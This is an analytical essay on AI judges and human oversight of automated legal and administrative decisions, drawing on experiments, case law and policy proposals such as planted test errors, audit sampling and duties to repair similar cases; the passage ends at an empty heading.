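Phillips's claim that a ruling made entirely by AI cannot be the act of a judge failed in Nevada, but it matters to a government deciding whether to let software give the final ruling. The question is whether people would lose anything if a program decided their cases as well as a judge does. Researchers have started by comparing how language models and judges decide, giving the models the same cases that earlier experimenters gave to real judges.

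### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 American federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case. The experiment varied from judge to judge whether the defendant was sympathetic, which should make no legal difference, and whether the lower court's decision fitted the precedent, which should matter.

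The judges were influenced by the defendant's character, but the fairly weak precedent had no detectable effect on them, according to a summary in MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017). This is roughly the opposite of what a textbook would predict. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in the same experiment.

With 31 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges saw each version, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain. A researcher can run GPT-4o on the case hundreds of times, but that only shows more precisely how one model handles one appeal.

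In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

Posner and Saran think GPT-4o is a worse judge because it decided like a student, and experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students are. They also think it is a strength that people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

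The experiment shows that a defendant's character affected the judges, but it can't show whether that was wise, which depends on what they were deciding. Suppose two men appeal against the same conviction on the same evidence, and one is remorseful while the other sneers at his victims. If the only question is whether the lower court applied the law correctly, a judge who frees only the remorseful man is punishing the other for being unpleasant. At sentencing, where the law usually lets a judge consider remorse, considering the same difference could be right.

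### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a question with a clearer answer. Two people who live in the same state have a car accident in another state, and one sues the other in a third. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given this problem to 61 federal judges, who each had 50 minutes. They varied three things:

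- **The court.** In Wyoming, a firm rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a looser standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.
- **The place.** The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and both drivers lived in the other of those two states.
- **Sympathy.** Either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party.

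A decision counted as correct in Wyoming if it applied the law of the state where the accident happened, and in South Dakota if it applied the law of the state where both drivers lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results, including for several other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
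| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' score could come from consistent habits as well as from random guessing. A judge who always applied the law of the accident state would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, which averages 50 per cent if the cases are evenly split between the two states. A judge who always chose the law that gave the injured person more money would also average 50 per cent, because that law is correct in half of the cases.

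There is some evidence of both habits. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a law blog, Klerman and Spamann report that judges meant to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the Wyoming rule instead, and that judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs under both. According to an earlier abstract by Klerman and Spamann (2021), many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. The first habit looks like a legal mistake, perhaps because no judge had a clerk to check the doctrine. The second might be a deliberate choice to compensate someone who was badly hurt.

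In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a technology forum, Posner and Saran define "error" as any departure from the law, but add that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. That caveat applies much less in Wyoming, where the rule leaves little room for discretion and judges still made mistakes.

The original experiment may have been in GPT-5's training data, since Klerman and Spamann had already published it. This probably doesn't explain the perfect score, because the experiment could have been in GPT-4.1's training data too, and GPT-4.1 got half the cases wrong. More likely, newer models are much better at applying legal doctrine. For a question like this one, we can no longer plausibly defend human judges on the ground that they know the law better.

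### Who writes the instructions

Most hard cases are hard because the legal answer seems unfair. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on this conflict between law and fairness, comparing about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, members of the public and legal professionals, including judges.

Katz and Zamir found that people tried to balance legal rules with justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide justly disregarded the legal rules. Requiring the models to give reasons or supplying them with precedents made little difference. Asking them to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

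If a tenant posts her objection to an eviction one day late because she was in hospital, a judge might look for a way to accept it, perhaps by reading the deadline generously. On these results, a model told to apply the law would probably reject the objection, and a model told to be fair would probably accept it. The person who wrote the instruction, possibly a contractor, would have decided her case and every other late objection in the country without hearing from any of the tenants. Newer models may balance law and fairness better, but somebody would still have to decide what balance to ask for.

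The choice of model also matters. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if the other party could be fully compensated. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. The systems gave advice, not judgments, but a court choosing between them would also be choosing an attitude to breaking contracts. Each system is very consistent, so a litigant who got the same answer from one model ten times might wrongly conclude that the law required it.

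### How much a better advocate helps

A judge hears arguments from both sides before deciding, but the experiments on formalism mostly left this out. The judge has to be open to persuasion for the hearing to matter, but not so easily persuaded that the side with the better lawyer gains an advantage.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this with 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. In every case at least one of the real judges had dissented, so either side could reasonably have won. Four models of differing ability wrote 1,200 arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty models, or versions of models, then acted as judges in about 24,000 trials. Each trial randomly assigned two advocates to opposing sides.

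Because of the random assignment, each advocate should win half the time if only the merits count. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that:

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one wins 150 of 200 trials and the other 50, *p* is 100/400, or 0.25, so the better advocate wins 25 percentage points more often than chance.

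Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. When the advocates differed most in ability, the better one won between about 66 and 79 per cent of the time if the judge was a large model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and between 75 and 91 per cent if it was a large open-weight model, DeepSeek or Qwen. Courts can run open-weight models on their own computers, which makes these models attractive for confidential files, so the models that are best for privacy may also be the ones that a good advocate can sway most.

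A low score is not necessarily a good sign, because a judge who decided by tossing a coin would score zero. The lowest figure in this comparison, a 63 per cent win rate, came from a very small model with its reasoning almost switched off. Suttle and Lillis also found evidence that some models seemed hard to persuade because they couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

They also tested whether the better advocates won by raising points the others had missed. If so, giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for some judge models and widened for others, which suggests that how an advocate presented a point mattered as well as the point itself.

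Nobody knows whether human judges would do better than AI judges. In *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, Suttle (2026) acknowledges that answering this would require experiments on judges. Good lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too. A litigant in person would want to know the answer before agreeing to an AI judge, although AI could also write her a better argument than she could.

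Models can also respond to things other than legal argument. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used 20 models as jurors in simulated criminal trials and found that early impressions tended to persist, that a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt, and that jurors favoured people they had an affinity with. The researchers had given the models juror profiles to imitate, so some of this came from the role. Still, the war crimes appeal does not show that sympathy never affects a language model.

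### The case for supervising the system

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed evaluating an AI judge by its written opinions. Experts would compare them with opinions by ordinary human judges, without knowing which were which. If the software persuaded the experts at least as often as the human judges did, Volokh would accept it as a judge. He thinks the software need not understand anything, because nobody can directly observe what a human judge understands either. His standard, in a line that Chen and colleagues quote, is that AI judges be "at least as fair as human judges".

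Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, makes a similar comparison for government agencies. Officials get tired, hold prejudices and disagree with one another, so he wants agencies to ask which procedure works better, not whether the software is perfect. That question is uncomfortable for defenders of human judgment in bail decisions, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm whose advice they overrode.

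Aziz Huq goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers accuracy, participation, reasons, individual treatment and effects on other people, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right to have a person decide. He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a forecast calibrated if about 20 per cent of the people it gives a 20 per cent risk go on to do what it predicts. Under his proposal, people could challenge a badly designed system for discrimination, invasion of privacy or a lack of due process, and a successful challenge would help everyone the system affects.

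Suppose officials decide 100,000 benefit claims and get 6,000 wrong, for thousands of unrelated reasons. A program decides the same claims and gets 3,000 wrong, 2,500 of them from the same cause, such as mishandling people with two jobs. An auditor who finds that cause can correct all 2,500 errors and prevent the same mistakes next year. Correcting the officials' errors would mean reopening the files one by one.

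An auditor can also test a program for bias by changing a claimant's name from Smith to Hussain and running the case again. This test is hard to run on a judge, who will remember the first version.

This kind of correction depends on someone looking for the fault. Until the auditor finds it, every claimant with two jobs loses, and the agency may be in no hurry. Michigan's fraud program was well suited to such correction and still ran for almost two years. The right Huq proposes would give those claimants a reason to sue over the whole system, but they would first need to find out how it worked.

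Calibration is also hard to apply to judgments such as whether a landlord acted "reasonably", because no later event settles them, as it does when researchers check whether a released defendant came back to court. Under Volokh's test, experts instead say whether the opinion convinces them, which avoids this problem. The test would work better if the experts also read the case file, since a convincing opinion can still leave out crucial testimony.

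These arguments are strongest where rules are clear, facts are on record and claims are numerous. Some lawyers would allow automation for some judicial tasks but not others. Smith, Howard and Edezhath, one of whom sits on the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals, propose a way to identify which parts of a court's work a good model could do without violating due process, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos, the former Master of the Rolls, distinguished cases by subject in a 2023 speech. He thought people might trust machines with commercial and compensation disputes quite soon, but would probably never accept them deciding something as personal as a child's welfare.

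### Mercy and changes of mind

In 1985 an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, even though the judge had told the jurors, in effect, that he had no defence in law. Nobody could make them explain the verdict or punish them for it. A program that follows the law in every case would have convicted him.

A programmer could build in some leniency, such as accepting objections that arrive up to three days late for medical reasons. But this would be another rule, and someone whose hospital stay made her four days late would still need mercy. A person can respond to a reason that no rule-maker thought of. Language models can in principle do this too, since they can read a letter about a hospital stay, but Katz and Zamir's models mostly disregarded such reasons when told to apply the law.

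People don't show mercy evenly. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring defendant if he was white. Anyone who defends discretion because of Ponting has to defend its use in Virginia too, or find a way to keep the kind of discretion used in Ponting while catching racially uneven leniency.

Courts also sometimes have to depart from their own precedents, as the Dutch Council of State eventually did with the childcare law. A model instructed to follow precedent would presumably have kept issuing rulings that ruined families. But the human judges had issued such rulings for years, so this is a reason to have someone who can change course, but it doesn't show that people do so in time.

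Eric Posner raised a related difficulty in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision but often leave out what moved the judge. A model may therefore have learned how judges write without learning how they decide. It is also impossible to be sure that a model's stated reasons produced its answer. The same doubt applies to human judges, as the omissions in their opinions imply.

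### Answering to an equal

A defence of human judges that relies on their skill gets weaker as models improve. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer one that would hold even if machines became better at judging. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving knows that he or she could be on trial for it next year, and the same is true of the judge. Software can't be judged in this way because it has no licence to lose and can't go to prison.

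Many people would object to being tried by a perfectly reliable machine, much as they would object to a wise foreign king who decided their cases well. They want the decision to come from someone who lives under the same law, and a concern for accuracy doesn't explain that preference.

The reversal is often only theoretical, which may limit the protection it gives. A federal judge with a good salary is most unlikely to have her own benefits stopped or be detained for missing a court date, and a caseworker who rejects fifty claims a day may never imagine herself as the claimant. The reversal is more real for jurors, whom courts draw from the general population, but juries hear only a small share of cases. Legislators who authorise a machine would also be subject to its decisions. This gives them some of the exposure that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want, though when they make the rule, not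 when it is applied.

Human judges can be held to account, though less than people suggest, as Phillips's failed lawsuit shows. A judge can still face public criticism or, in some American states, an election. She can also be asked at a hearing why she rejected an argument. Posner told his audience that when a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

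### Who controls the judge

Human rights law guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The wording doesn't mention people, since its drafters had no alternative to human judges in mind. Even if a machine could qualify in theory, it is hard to see how it would be independent in practice.

Governments are parties to many cases. If an interior ministry paid for the model that decided asylum appeals, it could change the instruction from "decide justly" to "apply the rules strictly". Going by Katz and Zamir's results, this change might turn thousands of decisions against the claimants overnight. To do the same with human judges, the ministry would have to change the law or replace the judges, either of which would be noticed. Handing control to a company doesn't solve the problem, because the company may have its own cases before the court and may change the model for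 reasons unrelated to law.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, took up this concern in a 2025 report on AI in judicial systems. She wants the judiciary itself to decide whether and how courts use AI. A court could gain some independence by running its own model, publishing the model's instructions and refusing to change them during a case, but most courts lack the money and expertise to do this.

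The objection based on democratic legitimacy is weaker than the one based on independence. Judges get their authority from a constitution or statute, and a legislature could give a program authority that way too, as Australia's has done for social security since 2001. The objection is stronger when the program has to settle a question that the law leaves open. A legislature can approve a formula whose results everyone can work out in advance, but it can't really approve how a language model will decide a case that nobody has thought of yet.

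### Whether people think machines are fair

The surveys described earlier suggest that most of the public does not see automated decisions as neutral. Experiments can test whether people object to how a machine decides or simply to a machine deciding at all.

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants profiles of loan applicants, each with an assessment of whether the applicant would repay. Some participants read that a statistical model had made the assessments and others that a human analyst had, but the assessments were identical. Participants rated the model's assessments as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret, starting as soon as they saw one mistake.

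In half of the conditions, the assessments were biased against women. Participants judged the model more harshly than the analyst for this bias, and rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model. If people generally react this way, a court could make its decisions look fairer just by putting a person's name on them.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap for judges, in stories about consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. A hearing and clearer decisions narrowed it. Their results suggest that people would see an AI judge that held a hearing as about as fair as a human judge who didn't. Many real procedures have a human decision-maker but no hearing, including the debt cases in Los Angeles.

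They also looked at why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the preference than the belief that a person can understand you. This part of the study was exploratory. If the result holds up, the preference may weaken as people learn that models make fewer legal mistakes, and opinion surveys would be poor support for the view that a human decision is valuable in itself.

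The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that adjudication depends on letting the affected person present proofs and arguments. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms if machines can't respond to reasons. Suttle and Lillis's models did respond to arguments, sometimes too readily, so a hearing before such a model could change the result.

### The AI arbitrator

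Private arbitration has gone further than the courts toward automated decisions. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, has an AI arbitrator. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing a robot judge for small claims, although the country is often cited as having one.

The software was first used for construction disputes that the parties agreed to arbitrate on documents alone. It summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary before the software analyses the case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final decision.

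Letting the parties correct the summary is an improvement on the British asylum system, where claimants can't see the summary of their own interview. A builder who notices that the software has missed an invoice can point this out while it can still affect the decision. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that Bridget McCormack, who is working on the system, reviewed complaints that lower-court judges had overlooked key evidence when she was chief justice of Michigan.

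The human arbitrator has a smaller role than the signature suggests. Suttle quotes the AAA's chief technology officer as saying the idea is "to let the AI lead", with a person there to "review and validate" what it produces. The arbitrator makes the final decision, as the bail commissioners in Dane County did, but starts from a finished draft.

The AAA could measure how much the human arbitrator contributes. It could ask some arbitrators to decide from the documents before they see the draft, and compare their decisions with those of arbitrators who see it first. If 80 per cent of the first group reached the same result as the draft and 97 per cent of the second group did, seeing the draft first would be changing about one result in six. The AAA would then need to find out whether those changes were improvements.

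Some developers want to remove the human decision-maker altogether. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, say that their product, Arbitrus, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. Because they are selling it, someone else needs to test the claim about quality. The saving could still matter a great deal to a small firm that is owed $40,000 and would otherwise have to give up.

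Arbitration is a better place than a criminal court to try automated final decisions, because the parties consent to it. Two building companies with lawyers can decide that a quick answer is worth some risk. That argument is much weaker for a consumer who accepted arbitration by ticking a box when she bought a phone. American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, which generally do not include a mistake of law. Courts elsewhere have started to react to awards that a person may not really have made. Suttle reports that a court in Quebec annulled one that seemed to be largely the work of AI.

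## The argument that human oversight gives false assurance

By signing an AI draft, a human arbitrator assures the parties that a person has checked it. Governments make a similar promise about much of their software, but Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that they usually can't keep it. Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk tools, and sorted them by what the person involved is expected to do.

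| What the document calls for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions that software makes "solely" by itself | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Human discretion over the result | 14 | The Wisconsin ruling on Eric Loomis |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The counts are weak evidence of how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern American risk tools that Green included because they were already controversial.

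### Why Green thinks these rules fail

Laws that limit "solely" automated decisions do not cover most high-stakes systems, because a judge or caseworker already signs the decision. Where no one does, an agency can avoid the limit by adding a token reviewer. Many of these laws also let people request human review afterwards, but only people who know about that right can use it, and the decision may already have harmed them.

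Rules that stress discretion assume that people use it well. Green cites research on police in London, who judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores freely, but Green thinks this mostly makes their decisions worse. None of the seven documents that ask for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. The documents suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system and understand how it works. But judges can already overrule risk scores, and explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

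Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. This is a good argument against relying on staff to check forecasts, but it is weaker when the reviewer has facts that the software lacks, such as a claimant's payslips. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores.

Green also argues that the promise of human review leads people to accept bad tools. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but when people objected, the service called the output only a "second opinion". The Wisconsin justices allowed judges to use COMPAS partly because it had not changed Loomis's sentence. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion if it does.

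Officials in these examples used human review to defend their tools, but they might have kept the tools without it. Michigan ran its fraud program for almost two years with no person involved in most findings, so some agencies evidently will use automated tools without human review to justify them.

### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. So did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy" and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, who had investigated badly but had not chosen the system.

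Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and its designers. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver faced possible criminal charges, although the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and its automatic braking was off.

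Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer received the blame in lawsuits and newspapers. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had found the software fault.

The British subpostmasters fit Elish's pattern closely, since they had the least control over Horizon and went to prison for its errors. In benefit agencies, the claimant is often the one who suffers, and nobody inside the agency does. Blaming the user is sometimes fair. The judge in Vijayawada who cited four invented precedents could have looked them up in minutes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law assign responsibility according to how a system involves people, because some failures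 are outside the reviewer's control.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers add a person to automated decisions without saying what the person is for. They take no side on whether software should make those decisions. They call the problem the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they assume that combining a person with a machine will provide the strengths of both. The combination may instead pair a slow, biased official with a program that ignores unusual circumstances.

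They list nine jobs that a person might have. The examples here apply them to legal decisions.

| Job | Example |
|---|---|
| Correcting | A caseworker checks a fraud flag against payslips |
| Taking over in a breakdown | Staff pay benefits by hand when the system fails |
| Giving reasons | A judge explains why she refused bail |
| Respecting dignity | An official listens to the claimant before deciding |
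| Bearing responsibility | A named manager answers for the decision |
| Standing in | A signature shows that the agency has done something |
| Slowing things down | An official must approve each debt notice |
| Keeping a job | An agency retains staff it no longer needs |
| Linking people and system | A clerk helps a claimant use an online form |

One person can do several of these jobs, but each needs different conditions. An official can slow down a large volume of debt notices without understanding any of them, but to correct them she needs the evidence, enough time and the power to cancel a debt. Both arrangements would satisfy a law that requires only "human involvement".

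### Making the agency prove it first

Green doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers and let the software run alone. He would make an agency publish a written case for any high-stakes tool before using it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency would have to show how far the decision needs individual judgment and how trustworthy the tool is:

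| | Little need for judgment | Great need for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy tool** | People decide, with the tool's help only if tests show a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy tool** | Software mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the tool's help only if tests show a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must test the combination. Green suggests starting with ordinary volunteers in a laboratory, then testing the people who would do the job, and monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval at a public meeting before they use surveillance technology.

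Michigan's fraud program would probably have failed an initial test, because it could not judge whether a claimant had meant to lie. A few hundred test files could have shown the problem before anyone lost a tax refund.

However, the proposal holds software to a stricter standard than people, because an agency must prove that a tool improves its decisions but need not prove that its staff decide well without one. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did worse than the algorithm. If a tool would have prevented some of their mistakes, delaying it also harms people, though nobody will be able to identify them. An elected body may also approve a cruel policy, as the Dutch parliament did when it passed a strict law on childcare benefits.

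### Over-reliance in the English courts

Someone in England harmed by a careless reviewer might already have a legal case. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several existing rules that could apply, although no court had used them for this purpose when they wrote. An official who follows a system's prompt without thinking may have "fettered" her discretion, meaning she has given up a choice the law requires her to make. If she looked only at the score, she may have ignored a relevant consideration or failed in her duty to find out the basic facts.

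On fettering, Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, a 1970 case about a company that wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister denied permission because his policy was to refuse it whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because in reality the wrong minister had made the decision. The case also supports an argument of improper delegation, which Kazim and Tomlinson don't discuss. If a caseworker rejects every claim that a program marks as high risk, the program has in reality made the decision, as the agriculture minister did in *Lavender*. The claimant would only have to show that the caseworker had left the decision to the program, not that the program was wrong.

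Proving this is the difficult part. A case is fairly simple if the decision letter plainly ignores an important fact, because the judge can quash the decision without asking whether software was the cause. If the letter mentions every important fact, the claimant needs evidence of a pattern, such as figures showing that officials almost never overrule the system. Kazim and Tomlinson warn that the government may not collect such figures in enough detail, or publish them.

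### Deciding before seeing the output

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes many ways to improve review. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS agrees with Green that review cannot make up for a bad tool, and it also favours public approval before launch.

The paper describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fairer system, and they tended to put their employer's interests first. An agency therefore can't rely on its reviewers' sense of fairness, especially if its managers reward speed.

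Reviewers can be required to record a decision before they see the software's recommendation. They then have to examine the file, and any later change of mind is visible. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice distorted their judgments, particularly when they saw it before making their own.

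People who make their own decision before seeing an AI's answer can still be misled by it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made an identification, saw the AI's answer and could then switch. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0 per cent among the American public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups also showed algorithm aversion about 45 per cent of the time, so people who decide first may also reject good advice.

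The main drawback of having reviewers decide before they see the software's recommendation is the extra time. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes and checking a recommendation takes five, deciding first in every case would quadruple the work. Doing it in a random tenth of cases would raise the average to six and a half minutes and still show the agency how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing the recommendation, but it would directly protect only that tenth of claimants. The method also works badly for fraud flags, because a reviewer who receives only flagged files knows that the software has flagged each one before she opens it.

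### Planted errors

Airport security staff search X-ray images for weapons that are almost never there, so their attention drifts. A technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fake weapons into the images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS thinks similar tests could keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. It also cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less blindly.

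Planting errors in a machine's output shows whether reviewers are checking it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI-written software, recommends tracking how many planted errors each reviewer catches over time and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. If a machine is known to make errors and a reviewer never overrides it, the reviewer isn't checking its work.

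An agency needs many tests to judge one person fairly. If a caseworker catches six of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow that range to roughly 50 to 70 per cent. At ten tests a month, reaching 100 would take ten months, so it makes more sense to use the tests to measure a team than to discipline an individual.

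Somebody also has to write convincing false files, which can contain only mistakes that the agency has thought of. A test with invented payslips would not have revealed that averaging income was unlawful. Tests of judgment are also harder to write than tests of fact. Everyone can agree that the suitcase contained a gun, but experienced officials may disagree about whether an asylum claimant is telling the truth.

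### Minimum time

A reviewer who has only two minutes for each case will probably accept the system's output, however well trained she is. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. Performance targets similarly led Robodebt staff to send debt notices without proper checks.

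A minimum time per case would limit such pressure. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on a default judgment request, while the students who audited past cases took 14. Adding ten minutes to each of 30,000 requests a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three more full-time attorneys. That is a modest cost for a large court, but the same rule would cost an agency with millions of claims far more.

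A minimum review time does not ensure that staff read the file, because they can open it and answer email until the ten minutes are up. Kazim and Tomlinson also describe research suggesting that people over-rely on automation when a task demands too little of them as well as when it demands too much. Requiring an average review time across the whole caseload would work better than a fixed minimum for every file, because the reviewer could finish easy cases quickly and spend half an hour on a hard one.

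### Sampling the decisions nobody questions

Managers tend to look at the cases where a reviewer disagreed with the system. Green describes agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, much as Michigan's consultant advised, which makes it easier to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking reviewers for reasons whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

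If caseworkers confirm 9,500 of 10,000 fraud flags and dismiss the rest, auditors who check only the dismissals will never see an honest claimant whom a caseworker wrongly confirmed as a fraud. If the auditors instead check 200 confirmed flags at random and find 20 mistakes, they can estimate that about 950 of the confirmed flags are wrong, give or take 400. They should reach their own view of each case before they see the caseworker's, or they may simply agree with it.

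The sample has to include both granted and refused claims, because appeals seldom reveal mistakes in granted ones, as with the American survivors' payments.

Which cases people review matters as much as how many. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer, as well as on her competence. If a program sends people only the cases it is unsure about, they will never see its confident mistakes. The EDPS recommends checking more of the risky and uncertain cases, which is sensible as long as some of the sample is random. A small group may also need extra sampling. If one claimant in 20 is a refugee, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten refugees, too few to show whether they are treated worse.

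Auditors usually look at decisions that have already taken effect, and they help only the people whose cases they sample. Those 20 claimants can get their money back, but about 930 others will not unless the agency looks for them.

### Publishing the figures

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Agreement alone doesn't show whether officers would notice a mistake, so an agency that publishes such a figure should also publish the results of audits and planted test cases.

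Publishing only an override rate could make review worse. If managers expect staff to override one case in ten, staff can meet that target by rejecting good recommendations.

An agency can also adjust its reversal rate on appeal, though this is harder. Suppose a tribunal would overturn 40 of 100 appealed decisions. If the agency concedes 30 of those 40 before the hearing, the tribunal will hear 70 appeals and overturn 10 decisions, and the published rate will fall from 40 to 14 per cent. The agency should count concessions as reversals and give the reason for each.

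The direct cost is low if the case system already records what the software recommended and what the official did. The figures would also give claimants some of the evidence that Kazim and Tomlinson say they need in court, so agencies may resist.

### Repairing every similar case

The most valuable measure may be a duty to correct every decision affected by the same fault. When an appeal succeeds, the agency would have to record what caused the mistake, search for other cases with that cause, correct them and tell the people affected.

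Michigan did something like this under pressure from the courts and reversed 44,000 fraud cases, according to a news report that Crootof and colleagues cite.

The duty needs limits, because some errors, such as a clerk misreading one date, may affect only one case. A tribunal can also be wrong, and an agency shouldn't have to reopen 50,000 files because of one eccentric ruling. The law could require the agency either to appeal by a deadline or to apply the ruling to everyone. Under that rule, the Australian department could not have quietly accepted its defeats over income averaging and continued the practice. The duty would also have to cover cases the agency concedes, or the agency could avoid it by paying off each claimant who was about to win.

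Repair can be expensive, and the agency may no longer have the records. But the cost depends mostly on how long the fault has lasted, which gives the agency a reason to look for faults early. Unlike the other measures, repair also helps people who never realised a decision was wrong.

### What reviewers are still good for

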